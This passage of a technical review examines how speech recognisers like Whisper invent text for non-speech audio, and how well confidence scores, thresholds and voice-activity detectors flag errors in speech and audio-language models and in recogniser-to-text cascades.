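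## Recordings that contain no speech

When a recording contains no speech, every word in the transcript is a hallucination, so errors are easy to count. But because none of the words are correct, researchers cannot use these recordings to test whether correct words score higher than wrong ones. They instead test whether a score distinguishes these recordings from recordings of speech.

Silence and noise may have been in the recogniser's training data. Whisper was trained on 680,000 hours of internet audio and its transcripts. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* that silence or music in this data may have been paired with arbitrary text. If many videos ended in silence with the subtitle "thanks for watching", Whisper could learn to give that phrase a high probability during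 silence, just as a language model can learn a popular myth.

### Whisper's two scores and its default rule

Whisper processes a recording in 30-second windows and computes two scores for each. The no-speech probability is the probability of a special token that marks a window without speech. The program reads it at the start of the output, where the model would otherwise predict a language token. The average log-probability is the mean logarithm of the transcript's token probabilities, which is equivalent to the length-normalised likelihood. The default thresholds are 0.6 for the no-speech probability and −1.0 for the average log-probability, which corresponds to a geometric mean token probability of 0.37.

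Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), who introduced Whisper in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, found that the no-speech probability was not reliable enough alone, so they combined it with the average log-probability. On seven sets of long recordings, the combined rule lowered the average word error rate from 10.6% to 10.2%. These were recordings of people talking, such as lectures and company earnings calls, so the improvement is little evidence of how well the rule works on clips with no speech.

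A confident transcript can override a high no-speech score. In the code that OpenAI (2022) first published, the program skips a window if its no-speech probability is above 0.6, unless the average log-probability of the transcript's tokens is above −1. Suppose Whisper gives the hum of a fan a no-speech probability of 0.95 but transcribes it as "thank you", with a geometric mean token probability of 0.5. The average log-probability is −0.69, so the program keeps the words. A later correction to the code, OpenAI's *Bugfix*, confirms that a window counts as silent only if its log-probability is also too low.

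The first version of the code also retried any transcript with an average log probability below −1, up to five times, sampling more randomly each time. Each retry was another chance for invented text to pass the threshold.

The override makes sense only if invented words have low token probabilities. Aparin and colleagues report that these probabilities are often high, and that the no-speech probability is often unexpectedly low.

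### How often recognisers invent words

Hallucination rates differ widely between studies, even for the same model and the same sounds. UrbanSound8K contains 8,732 clips of city noise, each up to four seconds long. *Calm-Whisper* (Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues, 2025) found that Whisper large-v3 produced text for 99.97% of them, most often just "so". *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, 2026) counted only the text that remained after a no-speech filter. *The Null Token Knows* (Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues, 2026) used 150 of the clips and counted any output that contained a letter.

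| Study | What counts as a hallucination | Whisper small | Whisper large-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala | text left after a no-speech cut-off of 0.6 | 12.3% | 76.1% |
| Aparin and colleagues | a clip that the combined rule accepts as speech | 67.0% | 95.2% |
| Borodin and colleagues | any letter in the output | 100% | 97% |
| Wang and colleagues | any output | not tested | 99.97% |

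The first two rows suggest how much the override matters. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala describe a filter that uses only the no-speech probability, while Aparin and colleagues applied both conditions. If their scores are otherwise comparable, the small model's no-speech probability was above 0.6 on most of these clips, but on more than half of all the clips a confident transcript would have overridden it. The invented words would then often have had a geometric mean above 0.37. (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala ran OpenAI's own program, so they may have left the override on, but in that case their rates should have been much closer to those in the second row.)

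Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, ran Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 files, after removing music and anything tagged as a human voice. The model produced words for 40.3% of them. "Thank you" and "thanks for watching" made up 35% of these outputs, which is consistent with Whisper having learned them from video subtitles.

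Clip length may explain why this rate is so much lower than the rates on UrbanSound8K. Barański and colleagues cut or extended 200 files to fixed lengths and found hallucination rates of 52.1% at one second, 11.6% at ten seconds and 62.3% at thirty seconds. Most clips in their main collection were ten seconds long. The same sound also produced different text at different lengths. The type of sound mattered less, with rates between 31% and 49% across six categories.

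The recogniser's design also affects how often it invents words. Whisper writes one token after another until it picks the token that ends the transcript. CTC and RNN-T recognisers step through the audio and can output a blank at each step, so an empty transcript is an ordinary outcome. In Borodin and colleagues' comparison of fifteen models, the six Whisper models wrote words for 74% to 100% of clips without speech, the five CTC models for 11% to 61%, and the two RNN-T models for 2% and 25%. None of the CTC or RNN-T models wrote anything for silence. Canary-1B, which works like Whisper, had the lowest word error rate on clean audiobooks (1.44%) but still invented words for 77.5% of the clips without speech.

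### Moving the no-speech cut-off

If 0.6 lets too much text through, the obvious remedy is a lower cut-off. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala tried this with large-v3 on three collections of sounds. Lowering the cut-off from 0.6 to 0.5 reduced the average hallucination rate only from 47.23% to 45.99%, and they concluded that adjusting the threshold was not enough. (The averages may be unreliable, because the small and large models have exactly the same rate on one collection, 21.35%, which looks like a copying error.)

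The results for the medium-sized model are more encouraging. Its hallucination rate fell from 29.49% at a filter threshold of 0.6 to 20.42% at 0.5 and 13.08% at 0.4. At 0.4, the filter rejected only 0.80% of real speech.

The test on large-v3 also didn't try cut-offs low enough to support the conclusion. At 0.5, the filter rejected at most 0.08% of real speech, so the cut-off could have been much lower. Another experiment in the same paper shows what a much lower cut-off would have done. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala edited the model's hidden states to raise its no-speech probability, but only for clips where that probability was already at least 0.05. The other clips kept their original text. The hallucination rate fell to 4.09%, which includes every clip that had text and a no-speech probability below 0.05.

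Without editing the model, a cut-off of 0.05 would therefore have left a hallucination rate of at most 4.09%. It would have rejected at least 2.86% of clean audiobook recordings and at least 1.40% of harder ones, because the edited model rejected those shares and every recording it rejected had an original score of at least 0.05. The actual rejection rates could be higher, although the scores for clean audiobooks were concentrated near zero.

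The low scores also explain why lowering the threshold from 0.6 to 0.5 made so little difference. At least 22% of the clips used to tune the method had invented text and a no-speech probability between 0.05 and 0.15. These scores are far too low as probabilities, but they may still be higher than those of most speech. Like the overconfident Model A, large-v3 may rank its inputs much better than its probabilities suggest.

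### The null-token study

Borodin and colleagues collected 630 clips without speech, including silence, noise, city sounds and instrumental music, and 430 clips of speech, many of them noisy, time-stretched or with several people talking at once. For each score, they chose the threshold that removed the most invented text while rejecting at most 10% of the speech.

Researchers compared the no-speech probability with the end-of-transcript margin, which is the raw score of the token that ends the transcript minus the highest raw score of any other token that could come first. If the margin is positive, the transcript is empty. They also tried making the model end the transcript more readily, either by adding a fixed bonus to the end token's score or by retraining the weights that produce this score.

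| Method, Whisper small | Clips without speech that still produced words | Speech clips rejected or left empty |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 96.2% | 0% |
| Cut-off on end-of-transcript margin | 89.8% | at most 10% |
| Cut-off on no-speech probability | 4.3% | at most 10% |
| Classifier trained on hidden states | 0.0% | at most 10% |
| Separate voice-activity detector | 1.3% | at most 10% |
| Bonus of 5 for the end token | 24.3% | 7.4% |
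| Retrained weights for the end token | 0.2% | 67.7% |

The two studies tested different models and allowed for very different losses of speech, which could explain the gap between the 4.3% and the small gain from lowering the cut-off in large-v3. For the small model, Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala's rates at a cut-off of 0.6 average only 19.1%, with no audiobook speech rejected. A further drop to 4.3% is plausible if up to a tenth of the speech in a harder set can be lost.

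Large-v3 may also have a weaker no-speech signal than other Whisper models. Borodin and colleagues tested how well the no-speech token's score at the first word position separates speech from non-speech. The AUROC was 0.814 for large-v3, the lowest of six Whisper models, compared with 0.878 for small and 0.953 for tiny, so larger models were not reliably better. However, Whisper's rule uses the no-speech probability from an earlier position, which these figures do not directly measure.

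The combined rule could widen the gap in practice. Borodin and colleagues applied a cut-off only to the no-speech probability. An operator who lowers that cut-off in OpenAI's program but leaves the log-probability threshold at −1 will still keep every transcript with an average log-probability above −1.

The poor result for the end-of-transcript margin is harder to interpret. A random score that rejected 10% of all clips would keep 90% of the clips without speech, so 89.8% is about what chance would give. But adding a bonus of 5 to the end token should empty a transcript at the first step exactly when the margin is above −5, and that bonus left only 24.3% of the clips with words. The bonus also acts at later steps, which might account for some of the difference, but the paper doesn't explain it. The end token's raw score had an AUROC of 0.835 in the small model and 0.999 in large-v3, so it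 seems to carry useful information.

The unmodified model rarely uses that information. On the small model's hallucinated transcripts, the margin at the first position averaged −7.8, a gap at which the likeliest first word is about 2,400 times as probable as ending the transcript.

### Probes of the decoder's hidden states

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a network's hidden states to find out what information they contain. Borodin and colleagues trained one for each layer of Whisper's decoder, the part that writes the transcript, to separate speech from non-speech at the first word position. The probe performed at chance before the first decoder block but reached an AUROC of 1.00 after it in all six models. With shuffled labels, the AUROC fell to 0.50, so the probe was not just fitting random patterns.

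The perfect scores may overstate what the decoder represents. All the speech came from one collection, FLEURS, and all the other sounds came from elsewhere, so a probe could partly be recognising differences in recording quality. Borodin and colleagues did not test this by holding out whole collections from training. The classifier that, according to the table, left no invented text has the same weakness. Aparin and colleagues trained detectors on the encoder's states and on sparse-autoencoder features for a harder task, predicting which non-speech clips Whisper's rule would accept. Their AUROCs on new sounds were mostly well below 1.

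### The cost in deleted speech

Borodin and colleagues then fixed their settings and tested the modified small models on 300 new clips without speech and 300 with speech. The unmodified model invented 32.5 words per minute of non-speech audio and deleted 1.6 words per minute of speech. With the bonus of 5, it invented 10.1 and deleted 17.6. With retrained weights, it invented 4.3 and deleted 33.0.

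The best model depends on how harmful a deleted word is compared with an invented one. In a recording that is half speech, the model with the bonus does less total harm than the unmodified model only if a deleted word is less than about 1.4 times as harmful as an invented one. A doctor dictating notes might well prefer the unmodified model and delete the false text by hand.

The deletions also occurred mainly in less familiar kinds of speech. The model with retrained weights returned nothing for 8.0% of clips with clean speech, 38.7% with accented speech and 42.7% with heavy noise. Borodin and colleagues did not run the no-speech cut-off or the voice-activity detector on the new clips, so the 4.3% and 1.3% in the earlier table come from the clips they used to choose the thresholds.

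### Translation models

A translation model can also receive input with no message. Borodin and colleagues gave two such models, NLLB-200 and MarianMT, empty strings, spaces, punctuation and random characters. NLLB-200 wrote words for 27.5% of these inputs and MarianMT for 7.0%. The end token's margin at the first step separated these inputs well from real sentences, with an AUROC of 0.999 for NLLB-200 and 0.911 for MarianMT.

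Adding a bonus of 6 to the end token reduced the rates to 1.0% and 0.0%, but it also shortened real translations and lowered their quality. NLLB-200's score on COMET, an automatic measure of quality, fell from 83.4 to 80.9, and MarianMT's fell from 79.9 to 75.6. The best bonus was also hard to predict from the margins. For MarianMT, the predicted bonus was 9.5, but a bonus of 3 best balanced the two kinds of error.

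Applying each model's output layer to its intermediate hidden states shows which token the model would output if it stopped at that layer. In MarianMT, the end token ranked first on average through the middle layers, and the last block reversed this. In NLLB-200, the end token's average margin over the top alternative stayed below zero at every layer.

### Voice-activity detectors

A voice-activity detector is a separate model that marks which parts of a recording contain speech, so only those parts reach the recogniser. It doesn't depend on the recogniser's token probabilities. In Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala's comparison, WhisperX, which adds such a detector to Whisper, had an average hallucination rate of 5.24% and rejected none of the audiobook speech. Its word error rate on clean audiobooks was 2.67%, compared with 4.07% for large-v3 alone.

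Some voice activity detectors prevent far more hallucinations than others. Barański and colleagues added other sounds before and after recordings of speech, and found obvious hallucinations in 21.3% of large-v3's transcripts. The share fell to 12.5% with the detector WebRTC and to 0.2% with Silero. Silero also cut the word error rate, which can exceed 100% because invented words count as errors, from 104.8% to 8.0%. But detectors also make errors on some inputs. Wang and colleagues cite an accuracy of only 61% for a version of Silero on ESC-50, a collection of environmental sounds, many of which it mistook for speech.

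The number of invented words also depends on what the program does with the parts that the detector rejects. Borodin and colleagues tested the turbo version of Whisper on 40 longer recordings with gaps between the speech. It invented 62.0 words per minute of gap. When they cut the gaps out and transcribed each stretch of speech separately, that rate fell to 4.7, and the word error rate fell from 7.4% to 4.5%. Muting the gaps without cutting them out raised the rate of invented words to 81.2 per minute.

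## Speech and audio models answering questions

A speech LLM can answer questions about a recording, such as which animal is calling or whether the speaker sounds annoyed. These answers can be right or wrong, unlike transcripts of recordings without speech, so researchers can again measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Two studies from 2026 did this with some of the same models and questions, and their results seem to conflict. Kuan and colleagues found that scores based on token likelihood were usually the weakest of those they tried, while Grace and Wang found that a token probability was the best overall.

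### The two comparisons

Both studies used four sets of multiple-choice questions. MMAU covers speech, environmental sounds and music, MMAR tests multi-step reasoning, MMSU covers the details of spoken language, and SAKURA has matched one-step and multi-step questions. The questions are hard, and even the better models get at least a quarter of them wrong. But they ask ordinary things about ordinary recordings, so there is no particular reason to call them out-of-distribution.

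Kuan and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on the MMAU benchmark and report an AUROC of 0.64 for predictive entropy, their main token-level score, and 0.84 for semantic entropy. Grace and Wang found a smaller difference in the opposite direction. Averaged over four models and five question sets, first-token confidence had an AUROC of 0.740, compared with 0.708 for discrete semantic entropy. They calculated discrete semantic entropy by sampling ten answers and taking the entropy of the shares that chose each option.

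Discrete semantic entropy appears in both studies, which makes it possible to check where they disagree. The table gives AUROCs for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B.

| Question set | Predictive entropy (Kuan and colleagues) | Discrete semantic entropy (Kuan and colleagues) | Discrete semantic entropy (Grace and Wang) | First-token confidence (Grace and Wang) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMAU | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.815 | 0.853 |
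| MMAR | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.697 | 0.742 |
| MMSU | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.794 | 0.821 |
| SAKURA | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.754 | 0.806 |

The two middle columns are nearly the same. Both studies also tested Audio Flamingo 3, and over both models and all four sets, discrete semantic entropy averages 0.743 in one study and 0.753 in the other, while the token scores average 0.629 and 0.793. The sampling results therefore agree, and almost all of the disagreement comes from how each study defines a token-level score.

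### What each study measured

Kuan and colleagues first generated an answer at temperature 0.1, which nearly always picks the most likely token, and graded it. They then sampled ten more responses at temperature 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and calculated predictive entropy from these whole responses. Their token-level score therefore describes responses other than the graded one. Grace and Wang instead took first-token confidence from the option letter that opens the graded answer.

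In their prompt, Kuan and colleagues asked for the best option but didn't specify how to write it. Suppose a model is certain of option b and writes "(b)" half the time and "The answer is (b)" the other half. Each response has a probability of 0.5, so the predictive entropy is 0.69. Another model always writes a bare letter, giving b a probability of 0.9 and c 0.1. Its predictive entropy is only 0.33, even though it is less certain of the answer. Semantic entropy ranks the two models correctly because it ignores the wording. The probability of the letter also ranks them correctly when the letter comes first.

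The temperature difference probably matters less. Semantic entropy used the same ten samples and did well, so sampling at 1.0 cannot by itself explain the poor scores.

Models can also favour an option because of its position. Grace and Wang placed the right answer in each position and averaged the results, while Kuan and colleagues don't describe doing this. The effect seems small on these four sets, because Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's accuracy differs by at most about four points between the studies.

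Varied wording in whole responses is therefore the most likely explanation for most of the disagreement. Neither study changed one part of the design at a time, so the studies do not show how much came from putting the letter first and how much from scoring the graded answer itself.

In Grace and Wang's study, first-token confidence still beat sampling by 0.032. Ten samples give only a coarse estimate of a distribution. If an option has a probability of 0.97, all ten samples choose it about 74% of the time, and the entropy is then zero, the same as for an option at 0.9999. Token probability distinguishes the two. The result fits the theoretical prediction that grouping answers by meaning adds little when the answer is a single letter.

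The studies also disagree about self-verification, and the definition of the token score cannot explain this disagreement. Kuan and colleagues asked the model whether its answer was true based on the audio, much as Ma and colleagues did with mathematics problems. For Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on MMAU, this check had an AUROC of 0.82. Grace and Wang asked the same model whether the audio supported its answer, and the AUROC was 0.588. Perhaps the wording of the request makes this much difference, as it did for written questions.

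### Answers without a list of options

Grace and Wang also removed the answer options and let the models answer freely. They dropped questions that made no sense without options and used a small language model to compare each answer with the reference. Average accuracy fell from 57.6% to 36.6%. The table averages the AUROCs over four models and four question sets (all but SAKURA).

| Confidence score | Mean AUROC, free answers |
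|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 0.697 |
| Maximum token entropy | 0.694 |
| Minimum top-token probability | 0.691 |
| Length-normalised likelihood | 0.680 |
| First-token entropy | 0.679 |
| Sequence likelihood | 0.661 |

First-token entropy lost its advantage, presumably because a free-form answer often starts with a word that doesn't indicate what the answer will be. The scores based on the least certain token in the answer did almost as well as semantic entropy and required about a tenth as much generation.

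In Grace and Wang's test, sequence likelihood trailed semantic entropy by 0.036. In Kuan and colleagues' multiple-choice test, predictive entropy trailed semantic entropy by 0.126, averaged over the two models that both studies tested. Scoring whole responses therefore doesn't always do much worse than semantic entropy. Grace and Wang scored the same answer that they graded, which may have narrowed the gap, but their questions were also in a different format.

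### Using confidence to trigger more work

A confidence score could be used to choose which questions to answer with a slower method, but even a good score can't help much if the slower method is less accurate. Kuan and colleagues had the model answer directly, then describe the recording and reason step by step only if its uncertainty exceeded a threshold. On MMAU, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B got 71% right directly, 75% with reasoning on every question, and 76% with the selective method, which used 41% as many tokens as full reasoning. On MMAR, full reasoning lowered accuracy from 59% to 54%, and the selective method got 58%.

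Grace and Wang showed models their own uncertainty scores and asked them to revise their answers. Accuracy fell by 10.4 to 12.3 percentage points, and by as much as 23.6 when the models reasoned first.

### Overconfidence on hard questions

Neither comparison reports the calibration of the answers' token probabilities. Bhattacharya, Kulkarni and Ganapathy (2025), in *Benchmarking and Confidence Evaluation of LALMs For Temporal Reasoning*, measured it on questions about the order, duration and number of sounds. They built the recordings by joining clips from ESC-50, a public collection of environmental sounds, so the difficulty probably comes from the task rather than from unfamiliar sounds.

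Qwen2-Audio answered about 49% of questions correctly on both duration and order, with expected calibration errors (ECEs) of 27.5% and 27.1%. On counting, it got 16.6% right, which is worse than random guessing, and its ECE was 60.3%. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence was between 76% and 77% on all three tasks, despite its much lower accuracy on counting. These figures come from 2,700 variants of only 45 original questions, so a few unusual originals could have shifted them.

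Models can be overconfident even on familiar inputs. In *Improving Audio Question Answering with Variational Inference*, Chen (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Omni-3B on three sets of audio questions and tested it on other questions from the same sets, which is as close to in-distribution as such tests get.

| Questions about | Accuracy | ECE, ordinary fine-tuning | ECE, variational fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
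| Marine mammals | 88.6% | 9.7% | 6.6% |
| Timing of sounds | 67.4% | 26.2% | 15.6% |
| Complex everyday scenes | 84.2% | 12.7% | 7.9% |

The accuracy column is for ordinary fine-tuning. The variational method learns a range of plausible values for each weight instead of a single value, then averages the predictions of eight models drawn from those ranges. It left accuracy almost unchanged but made the scores more useful for deciding which questions to decline. On the timing questions, the share that the model could answer with an error rate of at most 5% rose from 6.3% to 24.6%, which still leaves about three quarters unanswered.

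Kuan and colleagues measured a related kind of calibration. They asked the model, before it answered, whether it could answer correctly, and compared the probability of "yes" with the share of 100 sampled answers that were right. For Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on MMSU, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.212 on perception questions and 0.041 on reasoning questions, which they take as a sign that the model overestimates its ability to perceive. But the 3-billion-parameter version showed the opposite pattern, with an ECE of 0.093 on perception and 0.170 on reasoning, so the explanation may not hold for models in general.

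### Taking away the audio

A model may answer a question about a recording without using the recording. In *All That Glitters Is Not Audio*, Foo, Yang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a question about the source of a "moo" sound, which anyone could answer from the text. They tested eight models on three question sets, including MMAU and MMAR, and found that the models kept 60–72% of their accuracy on average without audio.

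Some of the correct answers without audio are luck, since a model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time. On MMAU, average accuracy was 68.6% with audio and 44.6% without it, so the models kept about 45% of their advantage over guessing. On MMAR, they kept 29%. These shares are smaller than the shares before correcting for guessing, but still large enough for a model to give many confident answers that don't depend on the audio.

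Grace and Wang tested what happens to confidence in that situation by removing either the audio or the question and keeping the answer options. Without the question, accuracy fell by only 3.5 points and the AUROC of first-token confidence by 0.010. The options often reveal what the question is. For example, a model given "a dog barking" and "a car horn" can infer that it should identify the sound.

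Without the audio, accuracy fell from 57.7% to 39.9%, and the AUROC of first-token confidence fell by 0.108. The table shows how well first-token entropy ranked the answers, averaged over four models.

| Question set | AUROC, full input | AUROC, no question | AUROC, no audio | Rise in entropy without audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQUA-Bench | 0.646 | 0.667 | 0.630 | 26% |
| MMAU | 0.821 | 0.786 | 0.728 | 33% |
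| MMAR | 0.700 | 0.707 | 0.606 | 19% |
| MMSU | 0.785 | 0.756 | 0.659 | 26% |
| SAKURA | 0.722 | 0.709 | 0.549 | 38% |

Grace and Wang report that average entropy rose by only 0.016, but the increase is larger than it looks because they divided the entropy by the logarithm of the vocabulary size. On this scale, a value of 1 would mean that every token in the vocabulary was equally likely. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, the average would have risen from about 0.70 to 0.89 in natural logarithms, an increase of 28%. The models' predictions therefore became somewhat less certain, but their average entropy stayed well below 1.39, the value for four equally likely options.

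At the same time, their errors became harder to find. For example, a model that receives no audio and must choose between a dog, a cat, a bird and a frog might always give "dog" a probability of 0.6. It is right only when the missing recording was of a dog. Because the text is the same every time, its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers, so the AUROC is 0.5. Confidence can still separate questions with obvious answers from the rest, which is probably why the AUROC stayed above 0.5 on average.

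A question about a missing recording counts as out-of-distribution in the sense that the evidence needed to answer it is absent, even though its text looks ordinary. Foo and colleagues left the audio out entirely instead of using a silent recording, because earlier work had found that silence itself can change a model's answers.

One remedy is to measure how much of the confidence depends on the audio. Grace and Wang ran the model a second time with silence in place of the recording, then multiplied the chosen option's original probability by its increase over the silent run. An answer with a probability of 0.9 scores 0.54 if its probability with silence is 0.3, but only 0.09 if it is 0.8. On SAKURA this score had an average AUROC of 0.774, compared with 0.724 for first-token confidence, but over all five sets it averaged only 0.677. The score penalises correct answers that the text alone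 already made likely.

### Unanswerable questions and invented sounds

*AQUA-Bench* (Kuan and Lee, 2026) altered ordinary questions to make three kinds of unanswerable question. In the first kind, the correct answer was missing from the options, so a recording of a barking dog might come with only "cat", "bird", "lion", "frog" and "none of the above". In the second, the options didn't fit the question, such as a list of moods for a question about an instrument. The third kind asked for something no recording could reveal, such as the colour of the dog.

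Questions about things such as colour are the clearest out-of-distribution cases, because they are the only ones for which the audio contains no evidence. When the right option is missing, the recording still contains evidence that the other options are wrong. Having to reject every option is unusual in a multiple-choice test, but it doesn't involve an unfamiliar sound.

Questions with the right option missing were nevertheless harder for many models. Qwen2.5-Omni answered 96.4% of the original questions about animal sounds correctly. On those it got right, it chose "none of the above" only 20.5% of the time after Kuan and Lee removed the right option, compared with 83.6% when the options were of the wrong kind and 86.5% when the audio couldn't settle the question. Explicitly telling the models that they could reject all the options helped every one of them. Much of the failure therefore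 comes from a tendency to pick one of the options offered.

Some of the failure to abstain also comes from a bias against the last option. AQUA-Bench always put the abstaining answer last. When Grace and Wang moved it to other positions, Audio Flamingo 3's accuracy rose from 19.7% to 54.5%.

*Understanding Sounds, Missing the Questions* tests a different failure by asking models whether a recording contains a named sound, which may be absent. *Towards Holistic Evaluation of Large Audio-Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that models could caption recordings accurately and still get these yes-or-no questions wrong. It also cites evidence that models tend to report sounds common in their training data. Such questions are hard but not clearly out-of-distribution, because the recording contains everything needed to answer "no".

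Kuan and colleagues compared confidence scores on AQUA-Bench and on questions from *Understanding Sounds, Missing the Questions* (2024). The table gives AUROCs.

| Questions and model | Length-normalised predictive entropy | Semantic entropy | Self-verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Unanswerable, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| Unanswerable, Audio Flamingo 3 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
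| Invented sounds, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Invented sounds, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| Invented sounds, Audio Flamingo 3 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.44 |

No score is best in every case. For Audio Flamingo 3, self-verification works best on unanswerable questions but does worse than guessing on invented sounds. Semantic entropy is the most consistent score, but it cannot detect an invented answer that the model repeats in every sample.

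The high figures for Audio Flamingo 3 on unanswerable questions call for some caution. The model got only 18% of all questions right in that test, perhaps because it rarely chose the last option. If so, its few right answers would come mostly from the answerable questions, and the AUROC would partly measure whether confidence separates answerable questions from unanswerable ones. With the options rotated, Grace and Wang found an accuracy of 55.5% and an AUROC of 0.685 for first-token confidence. The AUROC for another model, Phi-4-multimodal, was 0.510, which is close to chance.

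### Written text that contradicts the audio

Users often send a recording with text, such as notes or an earlier conversation, and the text can be wrong. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *When Audio and Text Disagree*, paired recordings with true, false or irrelevant descriptions and warned in the prompt that the description might be inaccurate. Qwen2-Audio answered 87.5% of general questions about sounds correctly with no description, 100% with a true one and 1.5% with a false one.

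Wang and colleagues also recorded the maximum token probability of each answer from Qwen2-Audio and SeaLLMs-Audio. With false descriptions, it was similar to or higher than with true ones, while irrelevant descriptions lowered it slightly. The high probability with false descriptions makes sense if it reflects the answer's agreement with the text, much as the probability of a final answer can merely reflect agreement with the reasoning before it.

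These comparisons of average confidence don't include an AUROC, but they imply that it would be poor. If half the descriptions were true and half were false, nearly all of Qwen2-Audio's right answers would come with true descriptions and nearly all its wrong answers with false ones. The AUROC should then be near 0.5 if confidence is similar in both groups, and could be below 0.5 if confidence is higher with false descriptions.

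Among these tests, false descriptions are probably the strongest candidates for out-of-distribution inputs, at least for the older open models. Wang and colleagues point out that standard datasets pair recordings with matching text. Their fine-tuning results also support this reading. After they fine-tuned Qwen2-Audio on 1,000 examples with conflicting text, its accuracy with false descriptions rose from 1.5% to 42.1% on questions about sounds and from 0% to 43.8% on emotions. On coughs, laughter and other vocal sounds, which the training did not include, it rose only from 11.8% to 17.7%.

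Later studies found the same preference for text in other models, but its strength varied widely between them. *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict* (Banerjee, Guntakala and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with written claims that contradicted a speaker's emotion, sex or sarcasm, and the models followed the text 78% of the time on average. In *DEAF* (2026), GPT-4o-Audio named the right emotion 93.6% of the time when the prompt stated it, but at most 2.9% of the time when the prompt or the spoken words conflicted with it. One would expect both figures from a model that relies mostly on the words.

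In *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen*, Billa (2026) changed one detail in the transcript of a spoken sentence, such as "three cats" to "five cats", and told the models to answer from what they heard. Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the false transcript in 16.6% of cases, GPT-4o in 23.2% and Qwen2-Audio in 63.2%. In tests in English and Japanese, a stronger warning that the transcript was deliberately corrupted reduced Gemini's rate from 19.0% to 3.8%. Billa did not measure confidence, so it is still unknown whether models that follow false transcripts less often are also less confident when they do follow them.

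## The probabilities that cascades and speech-to-speech models supply

A voice assistant can give a wrong answer because it misheard the question, or because it heard the question correctly and didn't know the answer. In a cascade, the first error comes from the speech recognizer and the second from the language model, and the token probability of the answer normally reflects only the risk of the second. A speech LLM or speech-to-speech model could reflect both risks in one probability, but its training may not produce that result. Most commercial voice models don't show users this probability.

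### What a cascade leaves out

Let a be the audio, t a possible transcript and y an answer. The text model in a cascade doesn't receive the audio, so its answer depends only on the transcript. The probability of an answer given the audio is therefore a weighted average over all possible transcripts:

P(y | a) = Σ_t P(t | a) × P(y | t)

A typical cascade passes only the most likely transcript to the text model, which computes the probability of the answer given that transcript. This probability does not include the uncertainty about the words, P(t | a).

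Suppose a driver asks a parking app, "Can I stop here for fifteen minutes?" at a place where the limit is thirty. The recogniser assigns a probability of 0.6 to the transcript with "fifteen" and 0.4 to the one with "fifty". The text model assigns "yes" a probability of 0.95 given the first transcript and 0.05 given the second. The cascade uses only the more probable transcript, so its probability for "yes" is 0.95. Accounting for both transcripts gives 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.59.

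The omission harms discrimination as well as calibration. If half of the app's recordings are this unclear and the other half are perfectly clear, the text model's score can be 0.95 for all of them, which makes it useless for identifying the less reliable answers.

Uncertainty about the words doesn't always make the answer uncertain. If the second transcript had been "Could I stop here for fifteen minutes?", both transcripts would have led to "yes" at 0.95, and the full value would also have been 0.95. Multiplying the recogniser's 0.6 by the text model's 0.95 would give 0.57, which is far too low. The sum avoids this by adding the probabilities of transcripts that lead to the same answer, much as semantic entropy groups answers that share a meaning.

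But the sum is only as reliable as the recogniser's probabilities. If the recogniser is overconfident and gives "fifteen" 0.98 instead of 0.6, the result is 0.932. Recognisers make this error in heavy noise and in unfamiliar domains, where the sum would be most useful. The ranking can still be correct, as it was for Model A. If the same recogniser gives clear recordings 0.999, the answers to them score 0.949, still slightly above 0.932.

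A recogniser can also turn an unfamiliar input into an ordinary transcript. *GSLM2* (2026) describes this problem in a cascade of Whisper and a small text model, tested on pairs of spoken words and invented nonwords. The text model should give the real word a higher likelihood, but Whisper may replace the nonword with a plausible word or phrase. If Whisper writes "brick" for the invented word "blick", nothing in the transcript should lead the text model to assign a low probability. A recogniser could replace an unfamiliar surname or drug name in the same way, and then only its own probabilities could indicate the error.

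### Passing the doubt on

Summing over every possible transcript is infeasible, but beam search already produces a short list of candidates. A developer could run the text model on each of the top four, rescale the four transcript probabilities to sum to one, and use them as weights to average the answer probabilities. This takes four runs of the text model and cannot help if the correct transcript is not among the four.

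Putting all the candidates into one prompt takes less computation and lets the text model use its knowledge to choose between them. Peng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive for Uncertainty*, tried this as a baseline for a system that asks the user questions. They gave GPT-5.2 a recogniser's four best transcripts and had it write a corrected one. The corrected transcripts were about as accurate as the question-asking system's on clean recordings of people reading newspaper text, but significantly less accurate on accented or distorted speech. If noise has hidden a word completely, all four candidates may be wrong. The comparison measured word errors, so it doesn't show whether seeing the alternatives improves the text model's own token probabilities.

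A developer could instead attach a confidence to each word in the transcript. *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers* (Latif, Sandu and colleagues, 2026) includes word-level confidence in the information that a recogniser should report to the rest of a voice agent. It is less clear how a text model would use it. To arrive at 0.59, the model would have to interpret "fifteen (0.6)" as a 60% chance, infer that the alternative was "fifty", and weight the two answers by those probabilities. There is little reason to expect ordinary training on text to teach a model to do this. The transcript would also have no confidence for a word that the recogniser left out.

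### Asking the user

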